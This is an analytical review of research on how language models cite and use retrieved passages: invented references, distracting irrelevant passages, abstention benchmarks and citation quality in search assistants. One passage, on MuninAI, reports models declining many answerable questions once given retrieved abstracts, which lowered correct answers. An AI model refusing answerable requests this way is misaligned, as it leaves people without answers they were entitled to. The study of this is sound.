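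Newer models still invent references when they have no search tool. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models released between 2023 and 2026 to supply it. In 55.4% of responses, the model named a paper that did not appear in any of four bibliographic indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%.

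Small models did worse here too. For every developer with models of several sizes in the test, the smallest gave the fewest references that led to a real paper. Llama 4 Scout gave such a reference in 2.2% of responses, and the larger Llama 4 Maverick did in 36.5%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references, 10.2%, partly because it declined to give a reference in 52.1% of its responses.

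These rates don't apply directly to a system with retrieval. Topaz and colleagues asked for a reference every time and gave the models no sources to choose from, whereas Kim and colleagues' models had 16 real passages and could cite as few as they liked.

The habit of citing may make the problem worse when search is unavailable. In *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a project on research-level mathematics, newer open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba cited far more than their predecessors when they had no internet access. The number of invented references per answer rose in all four pairs of models compared. Training with search tools may teach models to cite routinely, even when they can't look anything up, but *ResearchMath-14K* did not test this explanation.

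Models invent fewer sources when they can search, but they still invent some, and medicine is one of the weaker fields. When Rao and colleagues asked search-connected models expert questions, 17.4% of the web addresses that Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited in health care and medicine didn't work, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of these pages once existed but have gone offline. Letting the models check addresses with a simple tool and correct their answers cut the share of confirmed dead links to below 1% across all subjects, although the tool couldn't classify 10–20% of addresses.

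### Answers with and without retrieval

Both models gave slightly worse answers with the passages than without them. The table shows the change in percentage points:

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with no false statement | −6.0 | −1.0 |
| Statements that are true | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Answers with every must-have statement | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Must-have statements included | −0.4 | −5.4 |
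| Correct choices on the full MedBullets set | −0.6 | −3.6 |

All ten changes are negative, which is stronger evidence of a real decline than any single change, although the measures overlap. The largest change is in GPT-4o's share of answers with no false statement, which fell from 68% to 62%, a difference of 12 answers out of 200. If the two conditions had used different questions, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five. Both conditions used the same questions, so comparing the answers question by question could give a clearer result, but the paper reports no confidence interval for the difference. The models also generated their answers with some randomness, so a second run would have changed some of them.

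The paper's breakdown by question type doesn't match its overall results for GPT-4o. The breakdown shows a loss of completeness of about 8 points on patients' questions and 3 on exam questions. With 100 questions of each type, the overall loss should be about 5.5 points, but the paper reports 0.4 by one measure and 2.5 by the other. The breakdown fits Llama's loss of 5.4 points much better, so it may be labeled with the wrong model.

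### Whether irrelevant citations cause errors

To find out where the errors came from, Kim and colleagues grouped the statements in the answers by the kind of source the model had cited. The share of true statements in each group was:

| Source cited | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant passage | 97.1% | 93.8% |
| Irrelevant passage | 95.2% | 85.5% |
| Self-generated reference | 96.4% | 85.0% |

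For Llama, statements citing an irrelevant passage were false more than twice as often as those citing a relevant one (14.5% compared with 6.2%). For GPT-4o, the gap was only 1.9 percentage points. The paper describes self-generated references as the least accurate group, but this is true only of Llama.

The paper gives no confidence intervals for these gaps either. If each citation in the averages backed one statement, the 95% interval for the gap between relevant and irrelevant passages would be roughly 3 to 13 points for Llama and −1 to 4 points for GPT-4o. This estimate ignores the grouping of statements within answers, so the true intervals are probably wider. Llama's gap is likely to be real, while GPT-4o's could easily be noise.

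Even if the gap is real, irrelevant passages may not have caused the errors. Kim and colleagues write that Llama's factuality "dropped" when it cited irrelevant passages, but they compared different statements and did not assign them to passages at random. Hard or obscure questions probably have fewer relevant passages, and models make more mistakes on them anyway. The error may also lead to the irrelevant citation, if the model guesses wrong from memory and then adds a citation to support its answer (post-rationalisation).

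The grading could also have produced some of the gap. The relevance labels depended on the expert's answer, and annotators marked a model's statement true if it agreed with that same answer. Statements taken from relevant passages were therefore likely to match the expert's answer. Statements based on other passages more often concerned things that answer didn't mention, and annotators could mark a claim false if they couldn't verify it.

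The completeness results offer a better comparison, because they follow the same must-have statements with and without retrieval. The table shows how many of the statements the answers included:

| Evidence for the must-have statement | GPT-4o, without → with retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B, without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 68.2% → 71.7% | 50.5% → 56.9% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 65.3% → 60.6% | 57.2% → 56.0% |
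| Not retrieved | 64.2% → 62.1% | 51.3% → 44.8% |

The left-hand figures confirm that the groups differed before Llama saw any passages. Its answers included 57.2% of the statements in the second group but only 50.5% of those in the first. Comparing only the answers written with retrieval would have hidden this difference.

The gains in the first row and the losses in the second still can't be read as effects of citing a passage. Statements are grouped by what the model cited, and a model that includes a fact is more likely to cite the passage behind it. Successes therefore tend to fall in the first group and failures in the second, even if citing a passage has no effect.

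The third row doesn't have this problem, because which statements belong there depends only on the search results. The share of these statements that Llama included fell by 6.5 points when it had passages, and GPT-4o's share fell by 2.1 points. The passages contained no support for these facts, so retrieval seems to have made the models leave out things they would otherwise have said. This is the study's best evidence that unhelpful passages do harm, at least for Llama. However, it only concerns omissions, and it reflects the whole retrieved set, including any passages relevant to other points. To isolate the effect of an irrelevant passage, a test has to add one to an otherwise identical prompt, as controlled tests of distraction do.

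### Four errors

Kim and colleagues also read cases in which an answer with retrieval contained more false statements than the answer without it. These examples show how a passage can cause a model to make errors, but not how common each error is, because the researchers chose cases that had gone wrong.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly classified a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL as normal without retrieval, but classified it as abnormal when a retrieved passage gave an upper limit of 25 ng/mL. That limit did not apply to the patient in the question. The passage was on the right subject and contained the kind of number the model needed, so avoiding the error required identifying the limit as coming from a different context.

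GPT-4o made a similar error when a patient asked for the safest amount of Advil, a brand of ibuprofen, to take at one time. It answered 400 mg. Several retrieved studies had used 400 mg as the standard single dose for adults, but they tested the drug under particular conditions and didn't establish that 400 mg was safer than other amounts. The repetition across studies may have made the number look like a consensus.

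The poison ivy case is cruder. For the question "Is poison ivy contagious between people?", the search tool returned passages about Poison Ivy, the DC Comics character, and a 1992 film of the same name. Llama then described the character. The correct answer, according to K Health's *When to See a Doctor for Poison Ivy*, is that the rash and the fluid in its blisters can't spread poison ivy, but plant oil left on clothing or under fingernails can. Llama also received the question, so it could have ignored the passages. A collection that includes all of Wikipedia makes this kind of mix-up more likely than one limited to medical texts.

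In the last case, a patient asked, "How long does this year's flu usually last?" Without retrieval, both models explained how long a person stays ill. With retrieval, both gave the length of the flu season, because the passages discussed past epidemics. The passages changed how the models interpreted an ambiguous question. A check of individual facts might not detect this, because the new answer could have been accurate about flu seasons.

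These cases are more persuasive than the gaps in factuality as evidence that the passages caused the errors, because each wrong answer repeats something specific from the passages and the same model did better without them. In the prolactin and Advil cases, the search returned medical text that looked usable, and the model missed that it didn't fit the question. In the poison ivy case, the search failed badly, and the model still relied on what it returned. The label "irrelevant" covers both kinds of passage, although the kind that looks usable is much harder to reject.

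### Other medical tests

Several of the same researchers had found similar problems in a smaller pilot on eye care. Gilson, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Large Language Models with Domain-specific Retrieval Augment Generation*, gave GPT-3.5 100 questions that members of the public had asked ophthalmologists online. The search tool drew the ten closest documents for each question from a collection of about 70,000. The researchers then checked up to three references per answer:

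| | Without retrieval (252 references) | With retrieval (277 references) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.6% | 54.5% |
| Real, with minor errors | 34.1% | 26.7% |
| Invented | 45.3% | 18.8% |

Retrieval therefore cut the share of invented references by more than half. But only 173 of the 277 references, or 62.5%, came from the ten documents the model received. The abstract describes this figure as the share of retrieved documents that the model used, which can't be right, because 173 is about 17% of the 1,000 documents retrieved. The model generated the other 104 references itself. All 52 invented references must be among them, so half of GPT-3.5's self-generated references did not exist, compared with 13% for GPT-4o and 77% for Llama.

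The model's choice of citations also depended little on the search ranking. The documents it cited had an average rank of 4.9 out of 10, compared with an expected 5.5 for random picks. This isn't necessarily a fault, because the top-ranked documents may not have been the most useful. Nobody labelled the documents for relevance, so the pilot can't measure selection precision or recall.

Ten medical students and doctors then rated the answers to 30 of the questions from 1 to 5 without knowing which had used retrieval. With retrieval, the score for how well the references supported the answer rose from 1.85 to 2.49. Accuracy fell from 3.52 to 3.23 and completeness from 3.47 to 3.27, though the latter fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17). As in the later study, retrieval improved the references but made the answers slightly worse.

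Other teams report results from small losses to clear gains. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on ten sets of medical questions and found that retrieval usually changed the scores by only one or two points. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 82.8% on multiple-choice questions without retrieval and between 77.3% and 80.9% with it, depending on the collection. The largest gain on open-ended questions came when the questions were based on PubMed articles and the system searched PubMed abstracts. The researchers conclude that the main weakness is the models' use of evidence, but answer scores alone can't show whether the models used the evidence poorly or the search returned little of use.

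However, *RAG-X* (2026) cites meta-analyses in which retrieval improved medical answers with an odds ratio of 1.35. That would raise a model's accuracy from 60% to about 67%, for example. These analyses combine many systems and tasks, so retrieval could still lower accuracy on a particular set of questions.

The quality of the search may explain much of the disagreement. In *Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury*, the system searched LiverTox, a database about drugs that can damage the liver, and found the relevant entry for all 25 questions. Three liver specialists gave GPT-4o with retrieval the highest average rating of the six systems tested, while the two versions of GPT-4o without retrieval came last. Looking up a named drug in a specialised database is much easier than searching tens of millions of passages for the right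 ones for a patient's case history.

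## When models use irrelevant passages

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues found in *The Distracting Effect* (2025) that a better search returns fewer irrelevant passages, but the ones it returns are more likely to mislead the model. They measured how strongly individual passages mislead a model, then tested whether accuracy fell when they added those passages to prompts that already contained the right evidence.

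### The distracting effect

The test gives a model one question and one irrelevant passage. The model has to answer from the passage, or output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. Amiraz and colleagues count a passage as irrelevant if it neither contains the answer string nor entails the answer according to a natural language inference model. Abstention is therefore always the right response, and the distracting effect is the probability that the model does anything else:

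distracting effect = 1 − p(model abstains | question, passage)

The model only has to read the prompt, without writing an answer, so the measure is cheap to compute.

One question asks which film features the song "On the Road Again". The answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. An irrelevant passage reports that many people believe, incorrectly, that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Llama-3.2-3B abstained with a probability of only 0.032 when given this passage, so its distracting effect was 1 − 0.032 = 0.968. Another irrelevant passage describes other Willie Nelson songs used in films. The two passages had these effects on seven open models:

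| Model | Wrong film, with a disclaimer | Other Willie Nelson songs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The three smallest models almost never abstained on the first passage, even though it says outright that the belief is a misconception.

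One weakness of the measure is that it counts a model as distracted even when the model ignores the passage and correctly answers *Honeysuckle Rose* from memory, because the model has still failed to abstain. Amiraz and colleagues reply that they use the scores to rank passages for the same question, and that memory should affect all of those passages about equally. This is reasonable for rankings, but they also use fixed cut-offs to label passages as strongly or weakly distracting, and memory could affect those labels.

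### Which irrelevant passages distract most

Amiraz and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four types of irrelevant passage:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Related topic | For "When was Abraham Lincoln born?", the birth date of Lincoln's son Robert |
| Hypothetical | For the traditional fifth-anniversary gift, a custom that couples supposedly followed in ancient Rome |
| Negation | A statement that it is a misconception that students pay no tax on their earnings |
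| Hedged wrong answer | A statement that the Pyramids may have been built with an encircling embankment |

Of the four types, hedged wrong answers were the most distracting on average, and passages on a related topic were the least. This is probably because a hedged passage offers a specific answer, which the model can repeat without the disclaimer. The passage about *Smokey and the Bandit II* is of the hedged type, although it also denies the answer it offers.

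Passages from an ordinary search were also among the most distracting. The irrelevant passages that the search ranked highest had the strongest effect, which fell steadily down the list. With a reranker, a second model that reorders the search results by relevance, the irrelevant passages in the top five were even more distracting. Amiraz and colleagues explain that whatever misleads the search into ranking an irrelevant passage highly can also mislead the model. A reranker may still be useful, since it also moves relevant passages up.

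The seven models' scores were strongly correlated, so the more a passage distracted one model, the more it usually distracted the others. Amiraz and colleagues conclude that distraction is mostly a property of the passage. This holds for the order of the passages but not for the size of the effect, which ranged across models from 0.04 to 1.00 for the passage about the wrong film.

### How much accuracy falls

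The distracting effect describes what happens when the model has nothing useful to read. To test the harm in a more realistic prompt, Amiraz and colleagues gave each model a question with the right passage, then added either a weakly distracting passage (effect below 0.2) or a strongly distracting one (above 0.8). They tried both orders of the two passages and averaged the results. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

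| Model | Right passage only | With a weak distractor | With a strong distractor | Points lost to the strong distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 11.1 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5 | 74.1 | 67.1 | 11.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9 | 75.5 | 69.4 | 11.5 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1 | 81.5 | 73.3 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 80.4 | 73.7 | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 80.1 | 73.9 | 6.7 |
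| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 | 5.9 |

A strong distractor lowered accuracy by 6–12 percentage points. The largest model lost the least, but it still lost 5.9 points.

This is much better evidence of harm than the medical study could provide. The question and the right passage stay the same, so the added passage must have caused the fall. The extra length explains little of it, at least for the larger models. Llama-3.3-70B lost only one point when the added passage was weakly distracting.

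The size of the harm is harder to generalize. Amiraz and colleagues chose the strong distractors because models had already failed to abstain on them, so these passages are close to a worst case. But each prompt contained only one distractor, while a real retrieved set may contain several. The scoring is also lenient, because a response that includes the right answer counts as correct even if it also gives the wrong one.

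*Sieve and Sage* (2026) reports a larger fall in accuracy on medical exam questions, from 35.1% to 22.8%, when one passage in a retrieved set that had contained the answer was replaced with one that conflicted with the evidence. These percentages would fit a sample of only 57 questions, in which case the model got seven fewer questions right.

### True passages about the wrong year or place

A passage can be accurate and still mislead, as the prolactin limit did in the medical study. *MisleadQA* tests how models handle such passages with 959 multiple-choice questions. One question asks for the minimum wage in California on 1 January 2015. One passage gives the right figure, a second correctly gives the figure for 2016, and a third falsely gives the 2016 figure as the one for 2015. The last two support the same wrong answer. Models can also choose "Insufficient information".

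The researchers counted only questions that a model had answered correctly without any passage, so that a switch to the wrong answer would show the passage's influence. They tested six open models from 2024 and 2025. The table shows how often the models switched:

| Misleading passage | Alone | With the right passage |
|---|---|---|
| True, but about another year, place or entity | 29.3% | 0.9% |
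| False | 75.4% | 21.0% |

Including the right passage almost eliminated the harm from true but irrelevant passages, but false passages still misled the models about a fifth of the time. Models chose the wrong answer 38.1% of the time when the false passage came first, compared with 3.9% when the right passage came first.

The 0.9% looks much better than the losses in Amiraz and colleagues' test, but the task was easier because the models already knew the answers and each passage was a short claim that stated its year or place. When the researchers asked directly whether a true but misplaced passage applied to the question, the models rejected it only 62.4% of the time. Rejecting a passage didn't always stop the models from using it. When they had no other passage, they still chose its answer on 20.3% of the questions where they had rejected it.

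### Are random passages harmless?

Shi and colleagues showed in 2023 that irrelevant text could lower a model's accuracy. In 2024, Cuconasu and colleagues compared the effects of related and random passages. Related passages that lacked the answer lowered accuracy, but adding random Wikipedia passages raised it, by up to about 35% in some settings.

Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, got the same result when they repeated the experiment with its original, unusual settings. The models, Llama 2 and MPT, each had 7 billion parameters and ran at reduced numerical precision. The prompt asked for answers of at most five tokens (words or parts of words), and the software cut them off after 15. When they relaxed these limits and used newer models, accuracy with the right passage alone rose. The benefit of adding random passages became much smaller for Llama 3 and disappeared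 for several other models. Many of the original errors were cut-off or malformed answers, so the random text may have changed the form of the answers more than how the models used evidence.

Random text can also reduce accuracy. *URAG* (2026) added ten random documents to the ten retrieved ones, and accuracy fell sharply for most systems on two of three tasks. It held up on the third, which the models could already do well without retrieval.

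Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, looked inside five older open models to see how unrelated text interferes. In their running example, the model completes the sentence "The capital of Germany is". They placed different text before it and measured the change in the model's logit for "Berlin", the raw score that it converts into a probability:

| Text placed before the sentence | Change in the logit for "Berlin" |
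|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

A fall of 2.3 cuts the odds of "Berlin" to about a tenth. The sentence about computers lowered the odds almost as much as the false statement about Munich did, while the related fact about France raised them. The fact about France gives an example of the kind of answer needed. In a RAG prompt, where the model looks for the answer in the passages, the same similarity can make a passage misleading.

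Kukreja and colleagues traced part of the harm to a small number of attention heads, the components that control which earlier words a model draws on. These heads shifted some of their attention from the question to the irrelevant text and contributed less to the right answer. Blocking about ten such heads from attending to the irrelevant text restored an average of 57% of the lost accuracy across four tasks.

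### Tests on models released in 2026

No published test seems to have repeated Amiraz and colleagues' accuracy experiment on the leading models of 2026. The closest results come from other tasks and suggest that the best new models resist plainly irrelevant text well.

*QMFOL* (2026) adds irrelevant rules to logic problems. With 20 such rules, accuracy fell from 98.1% to 96.4% for GPT-5.4, from 99.7% to 98.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and much further, from 85.9% to 76.6%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding 600 tokens of filler barely changed the accuracy of an older model, Qwen3-32B, so length was probably not the cause of these drops. *GraphNIAH* (2026) hides the needed facts in long descriptions of networks. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 96–100% of its multiple-choice questions correctly with each of five kinds of distractor.

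Models still sometimes mistake text that closely resembles the right evidence for the evidence itself. In Verma's test with legal briefs, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 46% of the citations that led to the wrong page of the right case, and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 17%. Claude also rejected fewer valid citations, 5.4% compared with 11.9%, so some of the difference is because Gemini was stricter overall. The models only had to check citations, and they might do worse if they also had to write an answer.

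Recent models are also vulnerable to false information. *RAGStress* (2026) corrupted the documents behind a question-answering system and tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, without warning them that the documents might be wrong. The main effects on accuracy ranged from 10 to 71 percentage points. The test used false documents, so its results are weak evidence of how models handle passages that are merely irrelevant.

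### GaRAGe

Most controlled tests use one or two passages and short answers. *GaRAGe* (Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) measured how models use irrelevant passages in conditions closer to ordinary use. Its benchmark has 2,366 questions and more than 35,000 passages, about 15 per question. Most of the passages came from the web, and the rest came from collections that stand in for private files, such as company emails and financial filings.

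Professional annotators first labelled each passage as relevant or irrelevant to the question. They then gave each relevant passage one of four further labels:

- **Answers the question.** The information is correct and up to date.
- **Related information.** The passage doesn't answer the question alone but can add to a fuller answer.
- **Outdated.** The information is no longer current.
- **Unknown.** The annotator couldn't determine the passage's age.

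For example, one question is about the trends shaping pay in restricted stock units, a form of company shares, in 2024. The annotators labelled a passage about companies using AI to run their share plans as relevant. They decided that a passage about why companies offer these shares was irrelevant because it describes no trend.

The annotators also used the relevant passages to write an answer to each question. These answers averaged 192 words and five cited sources. For 427 questions (18%), the annotators decided that the passages were insufficient and the right response was to abstain.

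Sorodoc and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 or earlier on three main measures:

- **Relevance-aware factuality** is the share of answers that adequately address the question and whose factual sentences all have support in relevant passages. GPT-4o judged both conditions.
- **Attribution F1** is the F1 score of the model's citations, with the citations in the human answer as the correct set.
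- **Correct abstention** is the share of the 427 insufficient cases in which the model declined to answer.

The table adds ordinary factuality, which accepts support from any retrieved passage. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Factuality, any passage | Relevance-aware factuality | Attribution F1 | Correct abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 66.6 | 60.7 | 53.0 | 18.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.5 | 59.4 | 55.5 | 27.2 |
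| GPT-4o | 59.3 | 52.9 | 58.4 | 31.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.7 | 48.9 | 58.6 | 25.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 48.4 | 36.9 | 58.9 | 15.2 |

The difference between the first two columns measures how often an answer depended on passages the model should not have used. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet it was 15.8 points, so about one answer in six was adequate and fully supported but relied on an irrelevant or outdated passage for some of that support.

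Citing every passage gives a baseline for the attribution scores. If a human answer cites about 5 of 15 passages, a model that cites all 15 has a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 50%. The best models scored 58.9%, and two scored below 50%. This comparison is rough because it uses averages, but it suggests that the models' citations overlapped only modestly with the human choices.

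Attribution precision differs from selection precision because a model loses credit for citing a relevant passage that the annotator did not cite. This must have happened often, because about 86% of the passages for web questions were relevant. The attribution scores therefore probably understate how well the models avoided irrelevant passages.

Relevance-aware factuality also fell as the share of relevant passages fell. It was about 10 points lower when one-third to two-thirds of the retrieved passages were relevant than when more than two-thirds were, and another 20 points lower when less than a third were. Sorodoc and colleagues attribute this to models' inability to separate relevant passages from irrelevant ones. That is probably part of the explanation, but models also have less material for an answer when few passages are relevant.

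### Abstaining when nothing relevant was retrieved

The models' weakest results in GaRAGe were on abstention. Although the prompt included an instruction to say when the passages were insufficient, even GPT-4o did so in only 31.1% of such cases. No model wrongly abstained on more than 3.3% of the questions that the passages could answer.

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 models from 2025 and earlier. It used LLMs to alter questions that strong models could answer, or the accompanying passages, usually so that no reliable answer was possible. One alteration replaced "the East India Company" in a question with "the company" and added a sentence about the Dutch East India Company to the passage. Others removed a necessary fact or introduced a contradiction. In these cases, the model had to decline and choose the right reason from a list of six.

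Claude Sonnet 4 did best with a single passage, succeeding in 73.0% of cases. With several passages, its score fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached only 47.4%. These scores understate how often the models declined, because declining for the wrong reason counts as a failure. But the models also answered more often when the necessary fact was missing, on average in 57% of multi-passage cases compared with 12% of single-passage cases. A larger retrieved set probably gives the model more related text to build an answer from.

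The results on model size are mixed, although the abstract states that neither size nor extended reasoning improves performance. Llama 3.1's score for correct refusals roughly tripled between 8 and 70 billion parameters. OLMo-2's score rose from 5.1% at 1 billion to 19.3% at 32 billion, while Qwen 1.5's stayed below 17% at every size. The evidence on reasoning comes from one model, Claude Sonnet 4, which gained less than one point from up to 4,096 tokens of extra thinking.

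A test with newer models also found no clear benefit from size. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked 27 models about the video game Minecraft. The search covered only wiki pages from before April 2025, but 300 of the 1,000 questions were about items added to the wiki later. One question was how much protection copper horse armour gives. The retrieved pages list leather, iron, gold and diamond armour, but not copper.

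Asked about copper horse armour, Gemma 4 31B correctly responded that the passages did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B responded that the armour did not exist and would therefore give no protection. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro count Qwen3 32B's response as a failure, because an item missing from an old document may exist now.

On average, models abstained correctly on 17.1% of these questions without retrieval and 56.4% with five retrieved passages. Related passages can therefore help a model abstain when it lacks a fact. But when models could request up to two more rounds of retrieval, correct abstention fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions barely changed. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B first declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube. After more searches, it answered using a passage about a different creature, the Magma Cube.

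Adding a reranker and automatic rewriting of the search query also lowered the rate at which each of the 12 models tested correctly declined to answer. This is consistent with Amiraz and colleagues' finding that rerankers select more distracting passages, although the test didn't measure how distracting the passages were.

Larger models answered more accurately, but neither larger nor newer models were significantly better at abstaining. When models had passages, reasoning helped some and hurt others. Several recent model families often deny that the item exists, and when Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro counted these denials as abstentions, their finding about newer models changed.

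Models can also abstain too readily. In *MuninAI* (2026), Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 declined 75% and 50% of questions when given five retrieved abstracts, compared with 23% and 4% without any. When the search missed the right document, the models tended to treat the information as unavailable, even if they could have answered from memory. Both gave fewer correct answers with retrieval than without it. Many of these refusals would be right for a system that must show its sources, but not for one that only needs a correct answer.

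### Citations in commercial search assistants

Commercial search assistants generally don't reveal everything they retrieve, so outsiders can judge only the pages the assistants cite. To study these pages, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, put 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange forums to ten search-connected models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. They downloaded the cited pages where they could. Their dataset, CiteTrace, has 761,495 citations that they could check.

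A citation fails on fidelity if the sentence citing the page misrepresents it or isn't supported by it. This is close to a failure of citation support. A citation fails on suitability if the type of source isn't credible enough for the subject, such as a personal blog cited for medical advice. GPT-4o mini labelled the citations, and its labels agreed well with those of human annotators on samples (kappa of 0.79 or higher).

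Overall, 30.6% of citations failed on fidelity and 27.1% on suitability, but both rates varied widely between assistants. Only 8.0% of GPT-5's citations failed on suitability, but 42.3% failed on fidelity. Claude Haiku had the lowest fidelity failure rate, 12.3%, but 30.1% of its citations failed on suitability. Seo and colleagues describe this as a trade-off that affects every model. That may be too strong, because models from the same company had similar failure rates, which leaves little more than five independent cases.

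Larger models did only slightly better, if at all, than smaller models from the same company. Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku differed by less than one point on fidelity and less than two on suitability. Reasoning made a clear difference to fidelity in one pair. Perplexity's reasoning model failed on fidelity 18.0% of the time, compared with 34.1% for its ordinary model, but the two models' sources were about equally suitable.

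Seo and colleagues calculate that the provider accounts for 88–96% of the variation in citation quality, and infer that the search tools matter more than the models. Their data can't establish this, because models from one company share much of their training as well as a search tool. The suitability score also doesn't measure selection, because a blog may contain the fact that the answer needs and an official page may be irrelevant.

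All ten models reached the same conclusion on one question about vitamin A in fish oil, but they cited different sources. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs, and 80–100% of those citations failed on fidelity. Without seeing the retrieved passages, an outsider can't tell whether the search missed the government page or the model received it and cited a blog instead.

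## When models miss or misuse relevant passages

In *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*, Diehl and Lim (2026) asked language models, "Who is Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham's aunt?" One passage identifies Eleanor de Bohun as Humphrey's mother, and another identifies Mary de Bohun as Eleanor's sister, so the answer is Mary. A model that receives both passages can still fail in three ways:

| Failure | Answer | Passages cited | Selection recall |
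|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence not fully cited | Mary de Bohun | The one about Eleanor's sister | 1/2 |
| Evidence not used | Lady Anne Neville | One about another family | 0 |
| Evidence misunderstood | Eleanor de Bohun | Both | 1 |

GPT-4.1 Mini gave both wrong answers, but the citations are made up for this example. A test of the answer alone would miss the incomplete citation. So would RAGChecker's context utilisation metric, which ignores citations. Selection recall would miss the misunderstanding.

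### Complete evidence for correct answers

Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure*, built a benchmark called CiteControl to study correct answers with incomplete citations. It combines four datasets whose required evidence is known, with about 20 passages per question:

| Dataset | Questions | Required passages | Irrelevant passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepliQA | Factual, with the answer stated word for word | 1 | Other paragraphs of the same document where possible |
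| BoolQ-M | Yes-or-no, about invented people and things | 1 | Random paragraphs |
| MuSiQue | Multi-hop | 2–4 | 16–18 Wikipedia paragraphs |
| NeoQA | Two-step or time-span, about fictional news | 2 | 18 articles about the same series of events |

The main score is filtered recall, which counts only the questions that the model answered correctly. If a question has n required passages, its score is:

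filtered recall = required passages among the first n + 1 citations ÷ n

The limit of n + 1 citations allows one mistake but stops a model from getting full marks by citing everything. If a model correctly names Mary de Bohun but cites only the passage about Eleanor's sister, it scores 1/2. If it names the wrong woman, the question isn't counted in the score.

Buchmann and Gurevych tested 18 models, adding GPT-5.2 in a 2026 revision. The table shows filtered recall for eight of them, as percentages:

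| Model | RepliQA | BoolQ-M | MuSiQue | NeoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.4 | 44.6 | 14.1 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6 | 99.3 | 54.3 | 61.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.2 | 98.8 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.6 | 99.8 | 68.0 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.8 | 99.9 | 76.1 | 81.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.6 | 100 | 74.2 | 91.1 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 99.6 | 99.9 | 80.5 | 91.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 87.0 | 93.8 |

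Every model above 3 billion parameters scored over 95% when one passage was enough, but all the models did worse when they needed several. Size didn't always help, since Llama-3.3-70B scored lower on MuSiQue than the 8-billion-parameter version.

GPT-5.2's 87.0% on MuSiQue is an average over passages, and the share of its correct answers that cite every required passage is lower. Of the roughly 1,660 questions it answered correctly, it left at least one required passage out of the citations in 504, or about 30%. Llama-3.1-8B did so in about 83% of its correct answers.

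Filtering also means that each model is scored on a different set of questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered only 36% of MuSiQue questions correctly, compared with 69% for GPT-5.2, and the questions Llama got right were probably the easier ones. The true gap between the two models is therefore probably wider than the gap in their scores.

### Why models drop the earlier links

On multi-hop questions, the models usually cited the passage that states the final answer but often left out the passages that lead to it. In the Humphrey example, they would tend to cite the passage that names Mary and omit the one that identifies his mother.

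Word matching probably explains part of this. In MuSiQue, the last passage in the chain contains 97% of the answer's words on average, while the earlier passages contain only 7–12%, about the same as the irrelevant ones (10%). A model that looks for passages resembling its answer would therefore tend to miss the earlier passages. This fits van Dort and Heuss's finding that a small model chooses citations partly by matching names.

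However, models can cite a passage that doesn't contain the answer's words. In BoolQ-M, the right passage doesn't need to contain the word "yes", yet most models cited it almost every time. NeoQA's time-span questions ask how far apart two events were. Each event's date is in a separate article, so neither article states the answer. Most models had higher recall on these questions than on NeoQA's two-step questions, where one article does state the answer. Buchmann and Gurevych infer that when a passage states the answer explicitly, the model becomes more likely to cite that passage alone. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two kinds of question may differ in other ways.

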